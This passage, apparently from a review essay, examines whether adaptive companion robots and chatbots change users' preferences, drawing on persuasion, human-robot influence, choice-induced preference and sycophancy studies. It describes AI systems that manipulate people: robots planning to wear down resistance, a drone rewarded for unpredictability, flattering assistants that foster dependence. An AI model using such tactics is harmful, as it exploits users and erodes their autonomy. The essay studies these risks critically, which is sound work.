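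The pilot robot had no information about its users beyond what they told it during the tasks, and all 12 participants thought it would have been more persuasive with more personal information. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) reports a later experiment that tested this idea without a robot. In it, 113 people chatted online with an agent based on GPT-4 and divided up resources in tasks about fitness, nutrition and investment. The researchers gave some versions of the agent information about the user, some detailed information about the task, and some a description of their own personality as extraverted and assertive.

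Knowledge of the user and knowledge of the task each made the agent more persuasive, but an assertive personality had no significant effect. The agent's arguments became more personal when it had information about the user. The gain in persuasion came mainly from people thinking better of the agent and then of its message. Vonschallen and colleagues treat these findings as preliminary because the experiment had limited statistical power and tested only one language model.

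The information about the user included a measure of how readily that person conforms. ElliQ's makers likewise want it to learn which approaches work on its user. The experiment suggests that this general kind of knowledge increases influence, but it does not show how much each item contributed. The person's age or the transcripts of earlier conversations may have helped the agent most.

This experiment comes closest to the second premise, since the agent adapted to the person and the person's behaviour changed. But the agent had no body and dealt with each user only briefly. To separate the possible influence of a robot's body from that of its information about the user, an experiment would need four groups: a robot and a screen, each with and without that information. None of the experiments described here has that design.

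### Robots that plan their influence

In the studies described so far, a researcher decided how the robot would try to influence people, but a robot can also work this out for itself. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) define influence exactly in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. A robot's new way of behaving is influential if it earns the robot a higher expected total reward than its old one and the person acts differently in response.

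This definition does not refer to what the person wants. A car that cuts in front of a driver and makes her brake has influenced her, even though she wants to get home as much as before. The definition also excludes any change that doesn't benefit the robot, so the drift that Franklin and Ashton call an externality would count as influence only if it raised the robot's score.

Robots usually plan such influence by treating each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. For each action it could take, the robot predicts the person's best response, then picks the action whose predicted response gives it the highest score. In the experiments, the robot car lost points for collisions and lost more points the faster the human drove. It cut in front of drivers because that made them slow down.

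Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether this kept working over repeated encounters. Participants met such a car 36 times on a simulated road, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and another 45 chose online whether to yield or pass. They earned points for making progress without crashing.

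The car slowed people down at first, but by the end the drivers got significantly further along the road in all three settings. Online participants passed the car more often on the highway and at the intersection, but at the roundabout they had rarely yielded from the start. The people at the wheel had learned what the car would do and found ways round it. They had probably not just become better drivers, because they had practised until they reached expert scores before they met the car.

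Franklin and Ashton's argument would be weaker if every robot lost its influence this quickly. A robot that gets Ada to watch television a few times in the first fortnight will not make her prefer it.

Sagheb and colleagues trace the fading to the robot's model of the person. The Stackelberg car assumes that she will always react to the same action in the same way. Their alternative describes her at two levels. Her current strategy, z, might be to drive defensively. Her rule for changing strategy, φ, might be to yield whenever the car cuts in. Both can change after each step:

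new z = gₛ(situation, robot's action, her action, z, φ)

new φ = gₗ(situation, robot's action, her action, φ)

The function gₛ describes how she reacts in the short term, and gₗ describes how her way of reacting changes with experience. Earlier methods left out gₗ and so treated φ as fixed. In one of the team's simulations, for example, a driver stopped giving way once the car had cut in during more than three of their last six encounters. A robot that accounts for this possibility can stop cutting in before it reaches that point.

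The robot cannot observe z or φ, so it assigns probabilities to their possible values and updates them based on what the person does. It also plans ahead over many encounters. The full calculation often takes too much computation, so the team also tried a shortcut, using a drone.

Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone kept crossing their path. Each person met two versions of the drone, 25 times each. The ordinary Stackelberg version always backed off when the person came within a certain distance. The other version earned extra reward for keeping people uncertain about what it was trying to do:

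reward = task score + λ × (the person's uncertainty about the robot's aims)

Here λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. In practice the drone switched at random between bold and cautious crossings. It spent significantly less time backing away than the ordinary drone did, which means people gave way to it more. The ordinary drone's influence seemed to fade over the 25 encounters, but this trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The study is therefore good evidence that unpredictability helped, but only weak evidence that influence fades without it. Both papers report this experiment, so it counts as only one piece of evidence.

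The 2025 paper adds a driving study with the more complete method. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of the car, with 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection for each version. The first version played the Stackelberg game, the second played it with random noise added to its movements, and the third used the model of an adapting driver. All three slowed people down at first. The first two lost their effect as drivers learned to get round them, but the third was still crossing the intersection ahead of the human driver at the end.

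On average, drivers made significantly less progress beside the car with the adapting model. They also found that car harder to predict than the other two and said they had changed their driving more because of it. Random noise did not preserve the second car's influence, so a car has to anticipate how people will adapt and not just drive erratically.

The statistical tests in these studies treat many encounters with the same person as separate observations, so the results look more certain than they should with groups of only 11 and 20 people. The average age in both groups was under 24, and most participants were men.

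### From cars and drones to companions

A planning robot in Ada's home could use the same mathematics. The strategy z might be her current readiness to accept a suggestion, and φ might describe how she tires of being asked. A robot that modelled both could learn to leave her alone for two evenings so that she says yes on the third. It could also vary its wording, or find that she is most agreeable just after a call from her daughter. A designer would not have to program these tactics, because the robot could learn them with only a reward that went up when she said yes and a good enough model of how she changes.

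But driving is a poor guide to how strong or lasting such influence would be. The car's goal directly opposed the driver's, and she lost points whenever it succeeded, so she had good reason to look for ways to counter it. Ada doesn't notice any loss when she spends an evening watching television, and any harm to her friendship with her neighbour would be gradual. She may never start to resist, so a simple robot might keep its influence over her for much longer than the Stackelberg car did.

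In other ways, a companion robot has less power over people than a car does. A driver who ignores a merging car may crash, and a person who ignores a drone may walk into it. Ada can say no to her robot without consequence, or turn it off.

The tasks also set the participants' goals. Participants scored points for making progress, and the scoring stayed the same from the first encounter to the last. Such an experiment can show that people yielded more often, but not that anyone came to like yielding.

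The timing also differs. The 30 encounters at the intersection followed one another without a break, while Ada's robot would take a month to make 30 evening suggestions of a walk or television, and plenty of other things would happen to her in between. But these suggestions are only some of the robot's contacts with her. ElliQ's chief executive describes 45 contacts a day. At that rate, a companion robot would take four days to match the 180 encounters that each driver had in the longest of these experiments, and it would have years to learn how its user adapts.

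## Does changing what people do change what they want?

In the experiments described so far, robots got people to move ten francs, brake for a merging car or pick a different drawing. The experiments do not show that anyone came to want to do these things. The argument that changing what people do can change what they want relies on a view from psychology, set out in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences* (Ariely and Norton, 2008).

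The idea of revealed preference assumes that people choose what they already like. Ariely and Norton object that people often act because of passing circumstances that they later overlook. People then conclude that they must have liked what they did, remember that conclusion and rely on it the next time they choose. Ariely and Norton call this "self-herding" because a person follows her own earlier behaviour much as she might follow a crowd.

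Ada watched television for three evenings because she had a cold. A week later, she may remember the evenings better than the cold and decide that she must enjoy television. If Ariely and Norton are right, people can infer the wrong preferences from their own behavior, as her robot's user model did when it drew the same conclusion from those evenings.

Ariely and Norton leave open whether past actions change how much a person enjoys something or only her estimate of it. If only Ada's estimate has changed, she is choosing television because of a faulty memory, which a few good walks might correct. She is making no such error if her enjoyment itself has changed.

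### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of goods, had them choose between two they had rated about equally, then asked them to rate everything again. They now rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower. Psychologists repeated this "free-choice" experiment for fifty years and generally got the same result.

Researchers usually report the size of such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A meta-analysis of 18 free-choice studies found an effect of 0.61.

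But Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment will produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's liking for one art print is 8 out of 10 and her liking for another is 6, and her ratings vary by a point or so from one occasion to the next. At first, she happens to rate both 7. The experimenter treats them as equal and asks her to choose. She will probably take the one she likes at 8, which reveals a difference that her first ratings didn't show. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 8 and 6. The chosen print has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, as in Brehm's experiment, but she likes each print exactly as much as before.

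Chen and Risen found the same flaw in a study of four-year-olds. The study's researchers picked three stickers, A, B and C, that a child seemed to like equally. The child chose between A and B, and then between the rejected sticker and C. Only 37% took the rejected one. The researchers had expected 50%, so they concluded that rejecting a sticker made children like it less. But three stickers can be ranked in six orders, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of the three that put A ahead of B: ABC, ACB or CAB. B comes ahead of C in only one of these, so we should expect about 33% to take B even if no child's taste changed.

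To measure how much of the usual effect was spurious, Chen and Risen asked 80 people to rank 15 art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. In the first group, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. In the second group, they moved apart by 1.75 places, although nobody had chosen yet. The difference between the groups was well within the range of chance. In a second experiment, 100 people expected to take home the print they chose. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94 places, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

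Other researchers removed the flaw by using choices that revealed nothing about people's tastes. In one experiment, Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed meaningless strings of letters, and the experimenters decided which destination each person had "chosen". People later rated that destination higher than before. When a computer openly made the choice for them, their ratings did not change.

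Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four sets of results that dealt with the flaw and found an effect size (d) of 0.26, less than half the earlier estimate. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with no sign that unpublished failures had inflated it. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that a randomly picked person who made a choice would show a bigger shift than a randomly picked person from the comparison group about 61% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance.

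So choosing something does make people like it somewhat more, at least for a few minutes. Some evidence suggests that the change goes beyond what people report. In a brain-imaging experiment that controlled for the flaw, activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward, shifted in the same pattern as the ratings. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. One team tested people again after three years, but Izuma and Murayama point out that it did not report a significant difference from the control condition then.

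The effect may also be weaker in people of Ada's age, because it may depend partly on remembering what they chose. *Shaping Preferences Through Memory* reports a significant change among the younger participants in an experiment on 33 people aged 20 to 75. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but most of the other experiments tested students.

### Choices that changed nothing

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested whether choosing something makes people more likely to choose it again when real money is at stake. They offered people pairs of lotteries in which one was plainly better, for instance with the same prizes but better odds. Nearly everyone took the better one, so the experimenters could decide at random whether a particular lottery would be chosen or rejected. They then paired the lottery with a new one that was neither plainly better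 nor plainly worse.

Each person made eight of these second choices. Those who had earlier chosen the target lotteries chose them again 6.05 times on average, and those who had earlier rejected them chose them 6.02 times. The analysis covered 586 people and had a good chance of detecting even a small effect (d = 0.2).

Two differences between a lottery ticket and an evening's entertainment may explain this result. A lottery ticket has its prizes and odds printed on it, so a buyer has little need to look at her past behaviour to work out what it is worth to her. Ada has no such figures for how much she enjoys the serial. People who took the better lottery also knew exactly why they had taken it, so they had no reason to conclude that they especially liked it. Ada's reasons for watching the serial are less obvious to her, particularly if the robot has quietly made it the easier option.

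*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes from the research that choosing changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) reported that most researchers held a similar middle position, believing that consumers construct their preferences when these are new. A robot could therefore more easily give Ada a taste for a programme she has never seen than end her fondness for a walk she has taken for twenty years.

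### Self-perception and dissonance

Psychologists have two main explanations for why behaviour might change a preference. The first is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which Ariely and Norton build on. Bem proposed that when people's feelings are vague, they infer them from their own behaviour, as an observer would. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who remembers buying a certain shampoo, assumes she had a good reason and buys it again, having forgotten that she was in a hurry or that the shampoo was on special offer.

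The second is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and often relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a boring task and then paid them to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. Those who were paid a small sum later said they liked the task more than those who were paid a large one did. According to Festinger, the large sum gave people a good enough reason for lying, while those paid little reduced their discomfort by coming to like the task more. But Bem's theory predicts the same result. Someone who hears a man praise a task for very little money will assume that he means it, and the man may draw the same conclusion about himself.

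The two theories predict the same results in so many experiments that it is hard to estimate a separate effect size for each. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports a small effect of choosing even in 189 infants too young to speak, so the process may not always require the elaborate self-justification that either theory brings to mind.

Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. They asked students to write in favor of something they opposed, such as higher tuition fees, and told only some of them that they were free to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that students who feel free will change their minds more, because they cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote. Two meta-analyses of these induced-compliance experiments found effect sizes of 0.51 and 0.81.

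*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 recruits in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. It was modelled on a 1983 study that had only ten students in each group and reported a very large effect size of 2.40. One group wrote in favour of the unpopular policy after being reminded that this was voluntary. A second group was told to write the same kind of essay, and a third wrote freely about a neutral topic.

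| Group | Average support for the policy afterwards (nine-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for it on instruction | 2.66 |
| Wrote about something else | 2.14 |

Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse, but it did not change their attitudes (d = −0.03). Arguing for the policy did affect attitudes (d = 0.26 between the first and third groups), though the students who argued for it still opposed it.

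Critics replied that even the students who were instructed to write had felt moderately free. Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data and found that students who wrote against their own views changed their attitudes only if they reported a high degree of choice. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied for the replication team that this is a correlation, which could arise because students with strong opinions feel less free when they write against them and are also harder to persuade. Several earlier experiments had also reported the predicted effect even though their instructed students felt freer than those in the replication.

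Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance. But it is hard to have much confidence in the old estimates, because most of the earlier experiments they list had fewer than 25 people in each condition, while the replication had over a thousand.

The replication also casts doubt on the role of discomfort. Students who argued against their own views felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about something else. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the policy. If changing their minds had relieved the discomfort, one would expect the opposite. Vaidis and colleagues take the discomfort as evidence against self-perception theory, which does not predict it. That seems too quick, because students might feel uncomfortable and still change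 their minds for an unrelated reason.

The students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments. If so, we can learn little about Ada from the result, because she does not think of arguments for television while she watches it. But if a talking robot asked her each night what she had enjoyed about the episode, she would be producing reasons for liking it, much as the students produced reasons for raising fees.

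### Familiarity, habit and other people

These experiments mostly involve a single choice or essay, but a companion robot repeats itself. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people rated unfamiliar words and symbols more favourably the more often they had seen them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe this "mere exposure" effect as robust and replicated in many domains. People also tend to see more of what they choose than of what they reject, so some of the liking that seems to come from choosing may come from familiarity.

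Mere exposure can change a preference without any change in behaviour. If the robot played the serial's theme tune every evening, Ada might warm to the programme before she had watched an episode. The robot would then have changed her preference without first changing what she did, which the second premise of Franklin and Ashton's argument says it must do.

Habit works differently. After months of watching television at seven o'clock, Ada may reach for the remote control at that hour without expecting to enjoy it much. That counts as a new preference under Franklin and colleagues' broad definition, but not if a preference has to be something Ada enjoys or would endorse. To check whether her wants have changed too, someone could ask her at breakfast, away from the usual cue, how she would like to spend the evening. If she says she would like to go for a walk but then watches television anyway,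 the habit has changed what she does more than what she wants.

Repetition can also keep people doing something they no longer enjoy. Kanwal and Tran cite research on sunk costs, including a meta-analysis, showing that people persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Ada may be bored with the serial by its fortieth episode but still want to know how it ends.

Other people's behaviour and opinions also influence what a person wants. Franklin and colleagues distinguish descriptive norms (what most people do) from injunctive norms (what most people approve of). A robot could appeal to a descriptive norm by telling Ada that most of its users watch the serial, and to an injunctive norm by saying that people of her age think it wise to stay in after dark. But the conformity experiments that began with Asch are weaker evidence about preferences than their fame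 suggests, because they measured the answers people gave, which may differ from their private views.

### How the causes fit together

Franklin and colleagues combine these influences in a causal diagram of preference, behaviour, capability and choice architecture. Capability means a person's physical and psychological skills, such as stamina and willpower. Choice architecture is the environment in which a person acts, including other people and, for Ada, the robot.

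| Link | Reason given for it | Ada's case |
|---|---|---|
| Preference and behaviour, both ways | People do what they like, and come to like what they do | She watches the serial and grows fond of it |
| Behaviour and capability, both ways | Practice builds skill, and people avoid what they find difficult | Fewer walks leave her less fit, so she walks less |
| Behaviour and choice architecture, both ways | Surroundings affect actions, and actions alter surroundings | She keeps declining, so the neighbour stops calling |
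| Capability to preference | People tend to prefer activities they find easier | The hill tires her, and the walk appeals less |
| Choice architecture to preference | Likes and dislikes respond to what is present | The lit screen makes television tempting |
| Choice architecture to capability | Some environments teach more than others | A home arranged around the sofa gives her little exercise |

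In the diagram, a robot can affect Ada's preferences without any of the psychological processes that the laboratory experiments tested. If she walks less, walking becomes harder, so she likes it less and walks even less.

Extending the earlier arithmetic shows what this loop might do. Ada first preferred the walk by 1 unit, but the robot made television 1.5 units easier, so she chose television on 62% of evenings. Suppose that after a winter of this she is so unfit that the walk is worth 1.5 units less to her. She now prefers television by half a unit, so the robot's belief that she prefers it, which was wrong in the autumn, has become correct by spring. She will still choose television on 62% of evenings if the robot leaves the screen off, and on 88% if the robot turns it on.

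It is unclear whether her preferences have changed. She now ranks tonight's walk below tonight's television, which she did not do before, but she may value walking as much as ever and only dislike being out of breath. A few weeks of exercise could then restore her old choice, but if she has grown fond of the television serial, getting fitter would not be enough to change that. Someone trying to reverse the robot's influence would need to know which had happened.

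The diagram is a useful list of routes, but it does not show how strong any of them is. Franklin and colleagues cite research for each link separately and call the whole a preliminary framework. The diagram also rules out very little, since every pair of parts is linked in at least one direction. Only three arrows are missing: from preference to capability, from preference to choice architecture, and from capability to choice architecture.

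### When preferences are likely to change

In the lottery experiment, taking a lottery once did not make people more likely to take it again. This is enough to refute Franklin and Ashton's strongest statement, that any change in behaviour produces new preferences.

Good evidence supports the weaker claim that some changes in behaviour alter some preferences. Change is most likely when a preference is new or uncertain, and it also depends on the kind of preference. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and abstract values. They describe abstract values as relatively persistent. So a robot could change what Ada wants to do at seven o'clock without changing how much she values friendship, even if she sees less of her friend as a result.

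It is less clear whether the person must also have chosen freely. In the replication, telling students that they could refuse had no effect on their attitudes. In the holiday experiment, however, people's ratings rose only when they thought they had made the choice themselves, although Izuma and Murayama note that this effect was borderline significant. If that result holds, a robot that offers Ada a choice, as designers who want to respect her wishes would normally have it do, will change her tastes more than one that just switches the television on.

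Repetition could weaken or strengthen the influence of past choices. Ariely and Norton suggest that people might rely less on memories of those choices as they make many similar decisions and learn from experience what they really enjoy. They also suggest that such memories might gain influence because they come to mind more easily. In the first case, Ada would eventually notice that her evenings in front of the television were rather dull. In the second, each evening would make the next more likely, and a shift too small to notice in a laboratory could grow large over a year.

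## Has a robot been shown to change a user's preferences?

No study seems to have compared people who live with an adaptive robot with similar people who don't, and measured over time what both groups want in parts of life that don't involve the robot. Several studies have done part of this. The two most informative are a recent trial in which families put away a child's robot for eight weeks and a recent month-long trial of chatbots that acted more or less eager to befriend their users.

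Franklin and Ashton offer little direct evidence that a robot has changed a user's preferences. They cite a home study in which, by their account, people who preferred a robot to a computer went on to spend longer with the robot. The preference came before the behaviour in that study, but their third premise requires the preference to follow the behaviour.

### What people want from robots

Most before-and-after results concern people's preferences about robots. At an art exhibition, researchers gave visitors questionnaires before and after they met two robots, a machine-like one that responded to touch and a human-like one that talked. Beforehand, visitors said they liked soft materials, wanted to start any touching themselves, and would rather have a robot that could see than one that could touch. Afterwards, they preferred touching the hard, machine-like robot, preferred mutual contact,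 and chose touch over sight.

These stated preferences shifted within one visit, but the study had no control group that answered twice without meeting the robots, and the visitors had chosen to take part. Also, someone who says she likes soft materials and then enjoys touching one hard robot may still like soft materials as much as before, and has probably learned something about robots that she could not have known earlier.

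In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), people repeatedly said which of several robots they would rather work with, and over the trials they increasingly chose a robot that predicted their goals. The same explanation fits this result, since they may have wanted a helpful partner all along and needed time to notice which robot was helpful.

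Longer studies have much the same limits. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots in homes for up to six months and questioned the users six times. The users' opinion of the robot fell at first and later rose. De Graaf and colleagues connect the rise with the mere-exposure effect. If they are right, the users did come to like the robot more, though this took months. But the users were rating the robot itself, so the study does not show whether it changed their taste for anything else. Averages like these can also rise because disappointed owners drop out.

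Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, 2026) recorded what people did as well as what they said. Six blind participants walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks. When people blocked the way, a participant could ask them to move or press a button to have the robot ask. The average share of requests that participants left to the robot rose from 48% in the first week to 77% in the third. One man's share rose from 20% to 100%, while another's rose from zero to 57% and then fell to 13%.

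Two participants explained that the robot's voice carried better in a noisy crowd. Their goal of getting past people seems to have stayed the same while they learned which method worked. The study had no comparison group and the crowds differed each week, so it cannot show whether participants were learning in this way or growing to like having the robot speak for them. Similarly, if Ada accepts more of her robot's suggestions in March than in January, she may simply have learned that its suggestions are good.

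Recent home studies with older people mostly measure what users think of the machine. *Likable or Intelligent?* (2025) compared a Pepper robot with an on-screen character over eight weeks and had 23 older adults rate how they perceived each one. *Co-STAR* (2026) put a robot that delivers a therapy for dementia into homes for a week, and the six people who completed its usability questionnaire gave it an average score of 80.8 out of 100. Neither questionnaire would show whether a robot had changed what its users wanted, since a robot can be pleasant and easy to use without doing so.

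### Children who copy a robot

Experiments with children come closer to showing a change in preferences, because they measure curiosity, which could outlast the game. In MIT Media Lab's *Parle*, children played with a small robot dragon. In one version, the dragon expressed excitement about learning, wondered aloud what else there was to explore, and challenged the child. These children explored more freely and were more willing to seek out uncertainty than children whose dragon showed no curiosity. But they did not ask more questions, and the researchers suspected that this was because the dragon had not asked any.

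If they are right, the children copied particular things the robot did rather than becoming more curious in general. A later experiment by Ceha and colleagues is consistent with this. According to the review *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026), this robot did ask questions while learning about geology with a human partner, and people who recognised its curiosity reported feeling more curious and behaved more curiously.

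Park, Rosenberg-Kima and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Growth Mindset with a Social Robot Peer*, studied growth mindset, the belief that success comes from effort and not from fixed talent. They randomly assigned 40 children aged five to nine to play a puzzle game with one of two versions of Tega, a plush robot the size of a teddy bear. One version picked harder puzzles and praised effort. The other picked puzzles about as hard as the child's and made factual remarks, such as telling the child she had solved the puzzle.

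Before and after the game, each child heard ten pairs of statements from two cartoon characters and chose the character more like herself. For example, one character might say she likes school because she is good at it, and the other because she gets better at it. Children who had played with the effort-praising robot gave more growth-minded answers afterwards and tried harder at a difficult puzzle.

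This experiment has several strengths. Park and colleagues used a comparison robot, tested the children beforehand, and checked what the children did as well as what they said. They kept the test statements out of the robot's script so the children could not just repeat them. But a mindset is mainly a belief about ability rather than a preference, although liking school for one reason or another comes close to one. The experiment took only one session, so nobody knows whether the children still thought this way a week later.

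The experiment also did not test adaptation, because the game adjusted the difficulty of its puzzles to the child's performance in both versions. The versions differed in what the robot said and which puzzles it chose for itself. Park and colleagues showed that a robot can get a message across to children, but Franklin and Ashton are concerned that a robot could change people merely by adapting to them, without any message.

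### Putting the robot away

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, tested the effect of taking a robot away rather than introducing one, as most studies do. They recruited 40 autistic children aged five to nine who already had a Qrobot, a talking, penguin-shaped desktop robot that tells stories and runs quizzes. Half of the families, chosen at random, kept using it as usual. The other half put it out of sight and reach for eight weeks.

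| Measure | Source | Kept the robot (start → end) | Put it away (start → end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation | Guardian's rating | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Empathy | Guardian's rating | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Recognising emotions from pictures of eyes (out of 28) | Child's test score | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Anxiety | Guardian's rating | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |

Social motivation here means how much a child seeks, keeps up and enjoys contact with other people. This is close to a preference for human company, so this trial bears more directly on Ada and her neighbour than any other robot study described here. One mother said that from the third week without the robot, her son began bringing her picture books to read. Another child, who had kept his robot, still retreated to a corner with it when guests came. However, the children who kept the robot became less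 anxious.

By the end, the groups differed in social motivation by 1.75 standard deviations. This is a surprisingly large difference after eight weeks without a toy, and part of it may come from how Meng and colleagues measured it. The guardians knew whether the robot had been put away, and some may have expected its absence to help. Their expectations are less likely to have raised the children's scores on the test with pictures of eyes, which also improved, but that test measures a skill rather than what the children want.

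The families who put the robot away also changed other things. Guardians of 11 of the 18 children who completed the study without it reported more shared activities, such as reading and outdoor play, and nine reported more television or tablet use. The extra attention from adults may explain the difference. If the robot had been taking up time the family would otherwise have spent together, it would still be responsible in one sense, but any absorbing toy could have the same effect.

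If the guardians' ratings are accurate, the trial found an induced preference change, because the children would have wanted more human company without the robot. The trial cannot show that personalisation caused the change, because Meng and colleagues did not compare an adaptive robot with a non-adaptive one. They also took their last measurements while the robot was still away, and the children's new interest in people might not have lasted after it returned.

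### A month with a friendly chatbot

The largest relevant trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), used a chatbot rather than a robot. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing interest in the person.

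Kirk and colleagues controlled the model's warmth precisely with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it composed its replies. Multiplying the pattern by 1 produced the warmest version in the trial, and multiplying it by −1 produced a cold, formal one. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five strengths of the vector. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

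After every conversation, people rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more engaging.

The desire for more did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with the warm versions reported about six points more sadness at the end of each week's conversations. At the end of the trial, they also rated themselves about six points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. Kirk and colleagues call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking", terms psychologists also use in addiction research.

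Ada could likewise grow less fond of her robot's company but more inclined to seek it. Whether her preference for the robot had grown or shrunk would then depend on whether we counted her fondness or her inclination to seek it. A robot that recorded only how often she came to it would measure her preference as growing.

Kirk and colleagues also studied a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. A month later, the model's warmth had made no significant difference to how much they wanted AI companionship. So the effect seems to need repetition, as the argument about companion robots assumes. We don't know how long it lasts after repeated use, because the researchers took the month-long trial's final measurements in the last session.

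Some of the evidence for wanting is weaker than it looks. Sadness at parting rose mostly in the final week, when the conversations were about to end. Kirk and colleagues also grouped people by how their ratings changed over time and found that 23% wanted the model more while liking it less, but chance variation in the ratings would put many people in that group anyway. In the more reliable comparison between randomised groups, the warm versions produced about one extra such case for every 23 people. People also said they intended to seek AI companionship, but the trial did not track whether they did.

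The memory result fits poorly with Franklin and Ashton's argument. People noticed when the model remembered them, rating its memory 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without memory. But memory had no significant effect on how much they liked the model or how engaging they found it. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend, by three points. Warmth, which was the same for everyone in a given group, mattered much more than what the model knew about the individual.

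This trial is the closest anyone has come to testing personalisation over a month, and it gives little support to the idea that a user model is what changes people. But the model's memory consisted of summaries of past conversations, and it was not trained to use them to get a particular response. A companion robot that learned which approach makes Ada say yes would be using its knowledge differently, and it would be in her home all day. The findings probably apply in part to robots that converse through a language model, since a robot can use the same warm words, but the trial cannot show what a body would add.

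### Flattery and shared writing

Studies suggest that flattering AI assistants can affect how people want to treat someone else. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered a conflict with another person and received either flattering or more balanced replies from an AI. Flattery raised their conviction that they were right by 2.1 points on the rating scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.4 points. It also made them more inclined to use the AI again.

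These are stated intentions, given straight after the exchange. They matter here because they concern the other person as well as the machine. If Ada had quarrelled with her neighbour and the robot took her side, she might be less keen to ring the neighbour about a walk. A robot would not need a body or a human-like manner to do this. A human-like manner by itself had no significant effect on whether people felt they were right. Flattery increased the wish to return by about 0.8 points when the AI had a plain manner, but by only about 0.2 points when it had a human-like one.

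People also think less of an assistant that doesn't flatter them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated a strictly objective AI at 3.7 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering version at 4.5. They talked to all the versions for about the same number of turns, despite rating them differently. A maker who relied on users' ratings would tend to choose the flattering version, regardless of how it affected their quarrels.

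In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote a social media post with a language model that favoured one side of an issue. Their posts leaned towards the model's side, and so did their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. People who spent five minutes writing five sentences also shifted, so haste does not explain the effect. Attitudes are closer to preferences than a post is, but the study measured them only soon after the task.

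*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. The writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. The evidence is not strictly causal, but the same process could easily occur with a companion robot. Ada might reject every suggestion she dislikes and still end up with narrower interests, because she chooses only among the things her robot brings up.

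Accepting a suggestion is also unreliable evidence of what a person thinks. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political questions, and an AI turned their notes into paragraphs. The researchers asked them to edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they changed the text only 23% of the time, and usually very little. They may have left paragraphs unchanged without fully agreeing with them. Likewise, a robot study that counted accepted suggestions could mistake Ada's acquiescence for a new preference.

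### An experiment that could settle the question

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls for suitable comparisons and repeated measurements, because repeated choices alone do not show whether a preference already existed or was induced. For companion robots, the most useful comparison would be between a robot that adapts to its own user and one that replays adaptations made for someone else.

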